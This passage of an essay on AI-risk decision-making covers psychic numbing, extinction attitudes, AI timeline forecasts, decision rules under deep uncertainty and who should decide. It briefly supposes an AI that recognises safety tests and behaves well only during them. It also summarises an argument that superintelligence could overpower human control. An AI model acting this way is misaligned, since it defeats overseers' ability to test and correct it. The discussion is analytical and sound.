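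Slovic often cites another experiment, which he published with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein in 2007. People who had just earned $5 could give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study in 2023 with about a thousand participants and found no such effect. Their result seriously weakens the claim that one named child moves people more than statistics do. It is weaker evidence against numbing, because neither group was comparing a small number of victims with a large one.

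People judge quantities much better when they can see two side by side. Christopher Hsee showed this in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and as good as new, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the neat one ($24 against $20), while people who saw both offered more for the torn one ($27 against $19). Without a comparison, hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary.

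The shoppers in Atlanta were in a partly similar position. They knew roughly what share of the bird population was at risk, but each saw only one number of birds and couldn't compare it with the other two. Some of the apparent insensitivity to scale may come from asking people about one number at a time. A citizens' panel can avoid this by always comparing at least two options.

### Producing more than people can imagine

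Long before these experiments, the German philosopher Günther Anders argued more broadly that people's ability to make things had exceeded their ability to imagine what those things would do. He called this the Promethean gap in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), usually translated as *The Obsolescence of Man*. He had the hydrogen bomb in mind. A small crew can use one to destroy a city in minutes, but none of them can picture a hundred thousand deaths, let alone mourn them. Anders later called people of his time "inverted Utopians" because, unlike ordinary utopians, they could build a world they couldn't imagine.

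Anders thought this was dangerous because people normally hold back from harm they can imagine. Most people would find it very hard to kill one person standing in front of them, because they can see what they are doing. When they press a button, they see nothing to recoil from, and the larger the result, the less of it they feel. Anders called effects of this size "supraliminal", meaning too big to set off any reaction, much as a sound can be too high to hear.

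Slovic's work gives this some support, subject to the reservations above about replication. But Anders moved rather quickly from limits on what people can feel to limits on what they can responsibly decide. A water engineer can't feel twice as bad about 40,000 cases of cholera as about 20,000, but she will still use the numbers to choose the pipe that prevents more cases. Anders showed at most that one of the four abilities this report began with, imagining, fails at large scales. People can still evaluate without imagining, as long as somebody has laid out the alternatives.

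Anders thought people might be able to narrow the gap by training their imagination, and that they had a moral duty to try.

### How bad people think extinction would be

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone agrees that each is worse than the one before. Parfit asked whether the difference is greater between the first two or between the last two. He thought most people would choose the first two, but that the difference between the last two was very much greater, because the survivors of the lesser war could rebuild and their descendants might live on for hundreds of millions of years.

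In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's thought experiment to 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, with a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity instead of 99. Most people thought that humanity ought to prevent extinction, but, as Parfit expected, most did not find it uniquely bad. In the basic version, only about 23 per cent thought that going from 80 to 100 per cent killed was a greater loss than going from none to 80.

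Fairly small changes to the question raised that figure substantially. It rose to about 44 per cent when the species was zebras instead of humans, and to about 47 per cent when the catastrophe sterilised people and killed nobody directly. Asking participants to think about the long-term consequences, including that a surviving humanity could recover, raised it to about half. When they read that the survivors' descendants would have a future better than today's in every way, roughly 77 per cent found extinction uniquely bad.

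Schubert and colleagues conclude that people given the basic version focus on the immediate deaths and suffering, and think little about what would or wouldn't come afterwards. The sterilisation result fits this well, since that version involves no immediate deaths.

However, it would be a mistake to call these prompts corrections. A student who says that the measures would avoid 8,600 infections is wrong by any standard, but some philosophers defend the view that the loss of future people is no loss to anybody. A prompt that changes someone's mind about this may have taught her something or merely pushed her. The responses about zebras suggest that it sometimes teaches, since many people apparently value the survival of a species for its own sake and hadn't thought of applying this to humans.

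Matthew Coleman, Lucius Caviola and colleagues reported in a 2023 preprint, *How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, that Americans put the chance of human extinction this century at 5 per cent. They thought the chance would have to be about 30 per cent before preventing it became society's highest priority. Arguments for giving prevention a higher priority did little to change their views. They seemed to understand the arguments, but may have disagreed or given more weight to problems that are hurting people now.

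Hans Jonas, a philosopher who knew Anders from their student days, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979) that earlier ethics could concentrate on neighbours and near consequences because nobody's actions reached much further. Modern technology affects the whole planet and people not yet born, but our knowledge of its effects lags behind our power to cause them. Jonas concluded that we have a duty to picture the distant consequences and a second duty to let that picture move us, even though it concerns strangers. The experiments by Schubert and colleagues suggest that the first duty is easier than it sounds, because adding one sentence about the future changed many answers.

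Participants learned from that sentence what the future would hold, but no one can tell real voters that. Jonas's complaint was about foresight, and the record of forecasts about AI is long enough to examine.

### Early dates and late ones

In 1965, I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, but none was. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made a bolder forecast the same year, that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Vinge's forecast of 2005 to 2030 could still prove correct, though a 25-year range is not very precise.

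For their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts.

More recent forecasters have often erred the other way. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on all kinds of questions) how likely an AI was to perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3 per cent chance on average and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level in July 2025.

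The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for artificial general intelligence, which it defines demandingly as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Together, the experts' figures imply only about a 40 per cent chance that it arrives by 2050.

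In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This should lower confidence in the 2050 figure, but it doesn't mean that 2050 is too late. Experts can greatly underestimate test scores and still be right that the last few occupations will take decades, since tests are usually tidier than jobs.

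*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast to have overestimated the speed of change. Published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, the scenario described month by month how AI might automate AI research in 2027 and then become superintelligent. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for the first year. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event predicted for two years after publication would happen after about three. The group deserves credit for making predictions specific enough to grade and for publishing an unflattering result, but it graded its own work, and one year is a short test.

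On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, predicted dates have moved both earlier and later. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours noted in a 2025 review that the median for the first general AI system was about fifty years away in 2020 and had come down to 2031 by December 2024. In July 2026 the site's list of questions showed October 2032, so the event was hardly any closer than it had been a year and a half earlier. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made his three-year shift in the opposite direction four months later.

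Exponential growth bias can't explain this record by itself. If forecasters had all missed the compounding, their predictions would all have been too late. But those who predicted too early include Good, who more or less invented the argument from compounding intelligence, and the AI Futures Project, whose members build mathematical models of it. Their mistake was more like that of someone who multiplied the March 2020 cases correctly but didn't foresee that the growth would slow.

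### Medians decades apart

The wording of a question affects experts' forecasts too. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others estimated when it would be possible to automate every occupation fully, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, although they ought to be close because occupations consist of tasks. The first date was also 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted only a year before.

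Here are the recent forecasts together:

| Who, and when | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows down | 2027 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | Artificial general intelligence, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
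| The institute's experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, late 2023 | Every occupation open to full automation | 2116 |

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different events, and an AI that is superb at AI research might arrive years before one that is superb at everything. Selection probably also contributes, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it or forecast it as a hobby. But the table's dates for roughly human-level AI still range from 2032, within the next parliament or two, to the middle of the century, when today's schoolchildren will be in the workforce.

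Good presentation can't do much about this disagreement. In a Forecasting Research Institute project described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues had 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, read and discuss one another's reasons over eight weeks. Neither group shifted much. At the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

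The two groups were closer when asked about very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years. The worried group put the probability at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30. Both groups therefore took such an outcome seriously, and much of their disagreement was about how soon it might happen. Many of the sceptics were superforecasters, who are about as well trained in handling probabilities as anyone. But neither training nor a reworded question could make up for the lack of evidence about how quickly a kind of machine that doesn't exist yet would change the world.

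## Choosing when the outcomes cannot all be listed or imagined

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and someone who puts it at 0.12 per cent can use the same method to decide what to do, though they may reach different answers. For each option, they list the possible outcomes, give each outcome a probability and a value, multiply the two, and add up the results. The total is the option's expected value, and the standard advice is to choose the option with the highest.

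Weighing outcomes by their probability and value doesn't work if some of that information is missing. People may have no good basis for a probability, or no idea how good an outcome would be. They may also never have thought of the outcome, which decision theorists call unawareness. Planners speak of deep uncertainty when people don't know, or can't agree on, which model to use, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them.

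### A choice with everything listed

Suppose a government has to decide whether a company may switch on a powerful new AI system. Officials think the system will be either benign, which they value at +10, or harmful, which they value at −100. They put the chance of harm at 5 per cent. Proceeding now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and refusing for good has a value of 0.

They could also wait a year and study the system, at a cost of 2. If the study reveals the truth, they will proceed only if the system is benign, which is worth 9.5 − 2 = 7.5. If the study teaches them nothing, they will proceed anyway, because 4.5 is still better than 0, and end up with 2.5. If q is the chance that the study reveals the truth, then:

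value of waiting = 7.5q + 2.5(1 − q) = 2.5 + 5q

This is more than 4.5 only if q is above 0.4, so waiting pays only if the chance of learning exceeds 40 per cent.

Option value is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Here it comes entirely from the chance that officials will change their minds. A government that meant to proceed whatever the study found would just lose 2.

### Adding an outcome nobody listed

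Now suppose there is a third possible outcome that nobody at the meeting has thought of, in which the system works as promised but over twenty years people lose the ability to run anything important without it. Say this outcome has a 1 per cent chance and a value of −1,000, and the other two share the remaining 99 per cent in the same proportions as before. Proceeding is then worth about −5.5 instead of 4.5, and refusing is better. If the missing outcome had a value of +1,000 instead, proceeding would be worth about 14.5.

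The third outcome hardly changes the comparison between waiting and proceeding. A study designed to detect the listed harm would miss this outcome, which would therefore reduce the value of both options by the same amount. Waiting would still be better than proceeding if the chance of learning was above about 40 per cent. But even if the study was certain to detect the listed harm, waiting would be worth −2.6. The officials would correctly prefer waiting to proceeding, but wouldn't notice that refusing was better than both.

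Waiting looks much better if someone thinks of the third outcome during the extra year, so that the study can test for it too. Waiting is then better than refusing whenever the chance of learning is above about 21 per cent.

### Making room for surprises

An obvious remedy is to add "something else" to the list, which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. Past surprises can suggest a rough probability for it. For example, if one in ten approved drugs had later shown an effect that nobody had considered, a regulator might start with 10 per cent for the next drug. Giving the catch-all a value is much harder, because it includes marvellous outcomes as well as terrible ones. In the earlier example, a 1 per cent chance of something unlisted moved the total by about ten points, and officials who didn't know what it was couldn't have said whether the total would rise or fall.

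The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø worked on a different part of the problem, which is what should happen to the old probabilities when somebody thinks of a new outcome. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, evidence rules out some possibilities and the others become more likely in proportion. Under the rule that Karni and Vierø proposed in 2013, known as reverse Bayesianism, the list grows and the old possibilities become less likely in proportion. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives the rule as:

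π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F)

E and F are any two events the person already had in mind, π₀ is her probability before the discovery, and π₁ is her probability after it. In the example, a benign outcome was 19 times as likely as a harmful one. If officials gave a new outcome a 20 per cent chance, the benign outcome would fall to 76 per cent and the harmful one to 4 per cent, which is still 19 to 1.

The rule doesn't help officials choose the 20 per cent, which is the number they most need. It can also give the wrong ratio, because a new idea often brings evidence with it. Suppose an engineer points out that the system might recognise safety tests and behave well only during them. The officials now have a new possibility to consider, but also less reason to trust the tests that led them to 19 to 1. *Unforeseen Evidence* deals with such cases by combining the expansion of the list with ordinary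 updating. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson went further in 2021, arguing from counterexamples that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality.

The 2013 theory also did not cover people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) notes that Karni and Vierø later extended it to include them. In Karni and Vierø's *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), these people have beliefs about how likely such a discovery is, and they assign a utility to unknown consequences that may not exist.

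The model's estimate of that utility is based on people's choices, so it describes how a consistent person could treat the unknown, but not how she should. Two officials could both be consistent even if one dreaded every surprise and the other looked forward to them.

### Whether consequences can guide anyone

Unlisted consequences are a problem for ordinary decisions too. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who, on a compassionate whim, spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

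MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) sets out Lenman's argument against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences. Many actions affect which people are later born, and everything those people do is then partly a consequence of the action. Anyone can foresee only a tiny share of these consequences. If consequentialism were true, hardly anyone could tell whether an act is right, and it would be nearly impossible to know even whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. The argument's conclusion is that consequentialism is false, since he obviously did act wrongly.

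Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), points out that this is a problem for any plausible moral theory, not only consequentialism, because all of them give consequences some weight. She also argues that the effects of an act don't fade over time. Stopping to help an old lady across the road slightly changes many people's journeys, and that changes which children are conceived and what those children go on to do. We can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out either, just as someone who takes 10,000 steps, each left or right on the toss of a coin, ends up on average about 80 steps from where she started.

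So the unforeseen effects of helping the old lady are probably larger than the foreseen ones. Greaves argues that this needn't change the expected value of helping her. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. We should give both the same probability, so they cancel out in the calculation, even though the actual effects won't. An Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, likewise argues that high stakes we can't foresee don't undermine ordinary expected-value judgements. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Joanna Burch-Brown argues on statistical grounds that we have good reason to think some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others.

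Greaves is more worried by cases where there are real reasons on both sides and it is unclear how to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments aren't mirror images, so we can't just give them equal weight. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that even the simple ones are more troubling than she thinks.

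If the distinction holds, decisions about superintelligence belong in the same category as the bednets. Slowing development might give researchers time to make systems safe, or it might let a less careful developer catch up. Both could happen, and we can learn little about one from evidence for the other.

Greaves tentatively suggests that in such cases people should use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose the officials can't narrow the chance of harm any further than 5 to 15 per cent. Proceeding is worth 4.5 at the lower figure and −6.5 at the higher one, and breaks even at about 9 per cent. She considers three rules for deciding what is permissible:

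- On the liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some other option beats it at every probability in the range. Officials may either proceed or refuse.
- On the restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other option beats it at any probability in the range. Officials may do neither.
- On the third rule, which philosophers call supervaluational, it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible.

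The officials cannot work out from any of these which to choose. Greaves grants that a sceptic may be right to say that a rational person should settle on one probability and act on it.

In a series of essays in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni drew a more radical conclusion. He was writing for impartial altruists, meaning people who give weight to everyone their actions affect, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni's own *Cluelessness* (2026) reduces the argument to three premises:

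- To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to weigh all the consequences, would rate it higher.
- If we understand the consequences too coarsely, we can't say how that idealised self would compare the two actions.
- We do understand the consequences of our actions across the whole cosmos that coarsely.

If all three are true, impartial altruism gives nobody a reason to prefer any action, including working to prevent an AI catastrophe, to any other.

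DiGiovanni also considers the objection that the consequences we are unaware of could equally well be good or bad, so we should treat them as cancelling out. He answers that discovering one new consequence should change our beliefs about those still undiscovered, which would upset an exact balance. Another objection is that people are unaware of many things when they make everyday decisions, yet they aren't clueless. He replies that cluelessness starts when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the gaps, and that everyday decisions usually don't depend on such choices.

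*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* discusses the idealised self. If the first premise is about what a better-informed judge would conclude, we may be able to work that out indirectly, as patients do when they trust a radiologist's reading of a scan they couldn't interpret themselves. But others can check a radiologist's record, whereas nobody has ever compared a method of choosing with the verdicts of someone who could see all the consequences.

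The third premise is much weaker when applied to a legislature, which doesn't have to add up welfare across the cosmos. It can reasonably ask what a law will do for its own citizens and their children, and DiGiovanni accepts that unawareness often doesn't undermine decisions about local goals in familiar settings. But superintelligence wouldn't be a familiar setting, so legislators can't assume the same holds there.

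### If nothing at all could be predicted

As Bostrom argued in 1998, people would have no reason to try to make a singularity go well if they could predict nothing about the world after it. By the same argument, what comes after a singularity would give them no reason to hasten or prevent one. Only the effects before the event, such as lost jobs and higher electricity bills, would still matter. Someone who says we should stop because the future beyond a singularity is wholly unknowable is relying on a prediction that it might well be bad.

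A commenter on DiGiovanni's post suggested that we lose nothing by acting as if we weren't clueless, because if we are, no choice is better or worse than any other. DiGiovanni had anticipated this in the post, writing that other values, such as honesty and compassion, could still guide us even if total consequences didn't. That answer is persuasive for governments, which have promises to keep and rights to respect whatever they believe about the distant future. The commenter's argument also wouldn't help two ministers who disagreed, because each would carry on with what they already thought best.

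The consequences of a singularity are probably not completely unpredictable, because physical limits and the tendency of capable agents to seek energy and materials allow a few useful forecasts.

### Choosing to become someone else

People can know that an outcome is coming and still be unable to say how good it would be. The philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem well known. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you have one chance to become a modern vampire, who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Your friends and family have all done it and say it's wonderful, but they may think so because they are vampires now.

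Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't have learned any other way and changes what you care about. Her main real-life example is having a child. Before the experience, you don't know what value to give the outcome, and you have to decide whether to judge it by your present preferences or the ones you'd have afterwards.

A standard reply is to treat ignorance about value like any other uncertainty. A couple who don't know whether they would love or hate being parents can give each possibility a probability and take an average. Critics object that this leaves no room for a reasonable reluctance to try something completely unknown. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning*, treat these choices as cases of unawareness, in which the person doesn't know the possible outcomes but expects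 to find out. They argue that the principles of rational choice can be extended to cover such cases.

*Can We Make Rational Decisions to Transition to Justice?* asks whether Paul's argument applies to a society moving to democracy. Reports from other countries may show that some people valued the change and others didn't, but on Paul's view nobody can tell in advance which group they will be in.

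This is less of a problem for a parliament than it sounds. If 80 per cent of people in similar countries had valued the change, legislators could use that figure without knowing how any particular citizen would feel. Legislators also care about many things they can assess without knowing what it's like to live under the new system, such as whether people can vote and whether they will be jailed for criticising the government.

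Changing preferences are a more serious problem for a society. Center for Humane Technology's *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021) asks whether people should judge technology and social media by their current preferences or by the ones they would have as users. If a superintelligence shaped what people wanted, their later approval would be poor evidence that today's citizens should choose that future. No society has gone through a singularity, so there are also no reports from other countries to consult.

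Paul suggests that a person can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who she will become. An official can't reasonably offer that reason to citizens who would rather stay as they are. Unlike a person, a society can try some changes with volunteers first and compare them with everyone else, but this stops working once a change affects the whole world.

### Rules for choosing without reliable probabilities

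Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when probabilities are missing or disputed, and these rules can lead to quite different decisions in the same situation.

The most cautious rule is maximin, which selects the option with the least bad worst outcome. The worst outcome is −100 if the officials proceed, −102 if they wait, learn nothing and then proceed, and 0 if they refuse, so maximin selects refusal. The main objection is that it would still select refusal if the chance of harm were one in a billion. The result also depends heavily on which outcomes are listed. If somebody pointed out that refusing might leave the country without a cure for a future plague, a loss of 500, maximin would select proceeding instead.

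Under minimax regret, the officials compare each result with the best they could have had in the same circumstances, and choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the study is certain to reveal the truth, proceeding could fall short by 100 and refusing by 10, but waiting always falls short by just 2, the loss from waiting itself, so the officials would wait.

The usual objection is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options the rule selects, and it is hard to see why it should. Suppose someone proposes a defence programme that would be worth 12 if the system is harmful but would lose 50 if it is benign. The programme has a possible regret of 60, so the rule excludes it. But it raises the best available result in the harmful case from 0 to 12. The largest regret is now 14 for waiting and 12 for refusing, so the rule switches from waiting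 to refusing.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision-making for long-term policy. Instead of agreeing on one forecast, analysts run each policy through a large number of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They prefer a policy that does acceptably well in most of these futures to one that is best in a single forecast. A very small version for the officials, assuming a 50 per cent chance that the study works, looks like this:

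| Chance of harm | Proceed now | Wait and study | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 8.9 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 5 per cent | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 20 per cent | −12 | 2.0 | 0 |

Waiting does reasonably well in every row and scores at most 1.5 below the best choice, so people who disagree about the chance of harm could still agree to wait. The main weakness of this comparison is that analysts can only test futures they have thought of, and a computer can run a million combinations of the listed outcomes and still miss one that nobody listed.

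The precautionary principle has weaker and stronger versions. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its promoters show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version, applied consistently, would forbid everything, because refusing a technology can also cause serious harm. The example leaves out this harm by assuming that refusing is always worth exactly 0.

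Option value favours choices that officials can reverse, such as a limited trial or a permission that lapses if agreed warning signs appear. But waiting doesn't always keep the choice open. During a year of study, a foreign rival might build the system, or the opportunity to set international rules might pass. Officials might also be unable to learn what they need without building the system, in which case the study would mostly just delay the decision.

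### The cost of delay

In the example, waiting is better than proceeding now only if the chance of learning the truth is greater than the loss from waiting divided by 5. If the loss from a year's delay were 5 instead of 2, waiting would be no better than proceeding now, even for a study certain to reveal the truth. The choice therefore depends heavily on the loss from delay, and Bostrom has made two very different calculations of it.

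In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered how many people could live if humanity settled the surrounding galaxies. On a conservative estimate, each second of delay loses the potential for about a hundred trillion lives. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who counts all those possible people should still put reducing existential risk ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a minute fraction of the possible lives, while extinction loses all of them. By his calculation, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

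In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considered the question from the point of view of people who already exist. Nearly all of them will die within a century without some medical breakthrough, so he compared developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Someone with 40 years left, who could expect 1,000 if superintelligence went well, would live longer on average if the chance of catastrophe was below 96 per cent. Bostrom found that even high risks were often worth accepting, and that under many assumptions the best plan was to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

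The two approaches justify very different delays. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, and only the lives of people now alive count, then by a crude calculation, reducing the risk of killing everyone by one percentage point would justify a delay of about sixteen months, compared with more than ten million years in the 2003 paper.

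Most of the difference comes from whether possible future people count, and no experiment on an AI system can settle that. The 2026 calculation is also optimistic about medicine. If superintelligence added 20 years to people's lives instead of 960, someone with 40 years left would gain on average only if the chance of catastrophe were below a third. A government that accepted such odds would also be accepting them for people who had refused, unlike a patient who chooses risky surgery and risks only her own life.

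### Judging whether anyone understands enough

All these rules assume that the person choosing understands the options reasonably well. In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a way to check this understanding in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They worried that companies under time pressure, with AI drafting their paperwork, could produce a convincing safety case that nobody really understood. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use.

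Their protocol has five stages:

- The organisation names the decision, the person accountable for it, and what would follow from a mistake.
- Experts set out why the available understanding is good enough. They link the argument to evidence, look for contradictions and justify each deliberate simplification.
- The decision-maker shows that she understands the system, the safety argument, the decision, and why it is the right decision to be considering. For each, she has to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise.
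- Gaps go back to the experts, who may have to change the argument, the system or the decision itself.
- The process ends with a verdict that her understanding is sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient.

A minister also has to keep a list of what she doesn't understand. For each item, she records how much she does understand and whether the decision depends on it. She may not need to know how a test works if only its result matters. If the decision does depend on something she doesn't understand, she has to learn it, explain why she is justified in trusting someone else's understanding, or decline to decide.

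The main trial concerned a hypothetical robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. The team couldn't make a satisfactory case for deploying the agent, so they changed the decision to whether to pay for better controls and more evidence. This is much like choosing to wait in the example, and they reached it without assigning a probability to harm.

They also sketched how the protocol would apply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The decision was whether governments should sign a treaty that bans the development of superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues broke the book's main argument into four claims:

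- Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
- The resulting system's goals wouldn't be compatible with human survival.
- It could overpower human attempts to control it.
- People wouldn't get a second chance after the first lethal failure.

Even if all four claims are true, the case for signing also requires showing that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that governments must sign it now. Barrett and colleagues found that the book argues for these two claims much less fully. They also noted that its framing leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as people misusing less capable systems, as well as other ways of training AI that might be safer.

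The protocol sorts systems by how far anyone can test claims about them. Regulators often license things that don't exist yet, such as a new design of a known kind, based on earlier models and mature theory. Superintelligence has no such predecessors, so reviewers can judge only the quality of the reasoning and of the process that produced it. Barrett and colleagues suspected that nobody could answer all the serious objections to the book's case. For a system this unfamiliar, they recommend decisions that increase understanding along the way, such as deploying it gradually.

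The trial is encouraging about the questions but provides little evidence that the answers would be reliable. A small team played all the roles over 12 weeks, and nobody took the tests of understanding it had designed. For the book, the team did not reach the stage of writing a decision-maker's statement, so it did not determine whether anyone understands enough to sign or reject the treaty.

Their sketch also treats refusing to sign as reversible, because a country could join later. That is true only if superintelligence hasn't already caused the catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. Declining to decide has a similar problem. A company can leave a coding agent switched off until it decides, but developers can keep building while governments remain undecided.

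## Who should decide when nobody fully understands the stakes

While governments are undecided about superintelligence, the companies building it settle most of the questions themselves, including how fast to go and how much risk to take. Few people call this ideal, but some defend it as the least bad option. Others would give the decision to experts, the public, or future AI systems that know more than any of us, but they, like the companies, would be choosing something nobody has seen before.

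### Developers and governments

Developers can say that they know their systems best and can act within hours when something goes wrong. They also argue that freedom to build benefits everyone. OpenAI's January 2025 "economic blueprint" asks for straightforward, predictable rules and defends the freedom of developers and users to direct AI tools "as they see fit" (described in Fourie, 2025, *Deciding How to Respond*). The investor Marc Andreessen put the case more fiercely in a 2023 manifesto. He argued that AI could prevent many deaths, so letting people die by slowing it down is "a form of murder" (quoted in Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*).

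Andreessen counts the deaths that delay would cause, but he would also need to count the deaths that haste would cause and show that they are fewer. A company gains more than most people if its system works, while everyone shares the danger if it doesn't, so even honest, well-informed directors have a reason to accept risks that others would refuse.

Elected governments have a better claim, because voters can dismiss them and they have the legal power to stop a company. But in practice they depend heavily on the companies for information and cooperation. Fourie warns of "regulatory gifting", in which well-meaning officials weaken or redirect their own regulators in ways that suit the regulated firms. Elections also give voters limited control over AI policy. A voter who likes a party's health policy but dislikes its AI policy has one vote for both, and dismissing a government won't help if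 it has already allowed something irreversible.

### The case for experts

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) makes one of the best-known arguments for limiting political power to people who know enough to use it. He would keep elections much as they are but let only citizens with enough political competence vote. He doesn't discuss AI or propose rule by scientists.

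Brennan begins with three imaginary juries. One ignores the evidence, another relies on conspiracy theories, and the third convicts a man for being a Muslim. Brennan thinks no government should enforce their verdicts, even correct ones, because the defendant has a great deal to lose and can't walk away, which entitles him to a competent decision by competent people. He compares the juries to a doctor who picks a drug by asking a witchdoctor to read letters in alphabet soup. The patient might get the right drug, but the doctor has still exposed him to a risk he shouldn't have to bear.

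Brennan applies the same principle to voters because they, like juries, impose serious decisions on people who can't opt out. He adds that the principle applies to each decision separately, so an incompetent jury's verdict isn't justified by the fact that most juries do well.

The principle seems to fit superintelligence, since the stakes are extremely high and nobody could opt out. But we trust a surgeon because she and others like her have done the operation before, and nobody has steered a society through a singularity. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) point out that even with detailed knowledge of today's AI, we can't be certain what a future general intelligence would be like. They argue that experts disagree mainly about three questions that technical work can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and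 whether progress will keep accelerating. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped start the present boom, has said that he is "mildly depressed" and that the difference between optimists and pessimists is largely one of temperament.

Politicians can easily mistake a warning from many experts for a consensus. In May 2023, Hinton and many other researchers signed a statement warning that AI might cause human extinction. Within two weeks, the UN Secretary-General was calling for global action and, according to Fisher and Severini, presenting the warning as if all experts agreed. Fisher and Severini propose consulting more kinds of experts, including political theorists and philosophers of history and technology, but that would still leave out most citizens.

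The competence Brennan's principle requires is closer to careful reasoning from the available evidence than to knowledge of what a singularity would bring. Some engineers would meet that standard, and so might a panel of nurses and bus drivers who had spent several weeks on the subject. Requiring knowledge of what a singularity would bring would disqualify everyone, including the engineers. The principle is a good reason to demand careful decisions about AI, but not to leave those decisions to AI researchers.

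Experts should still have the last word on narrower questions where they do have a record, such as whether a test was properly run.

### Risks that people did not choose

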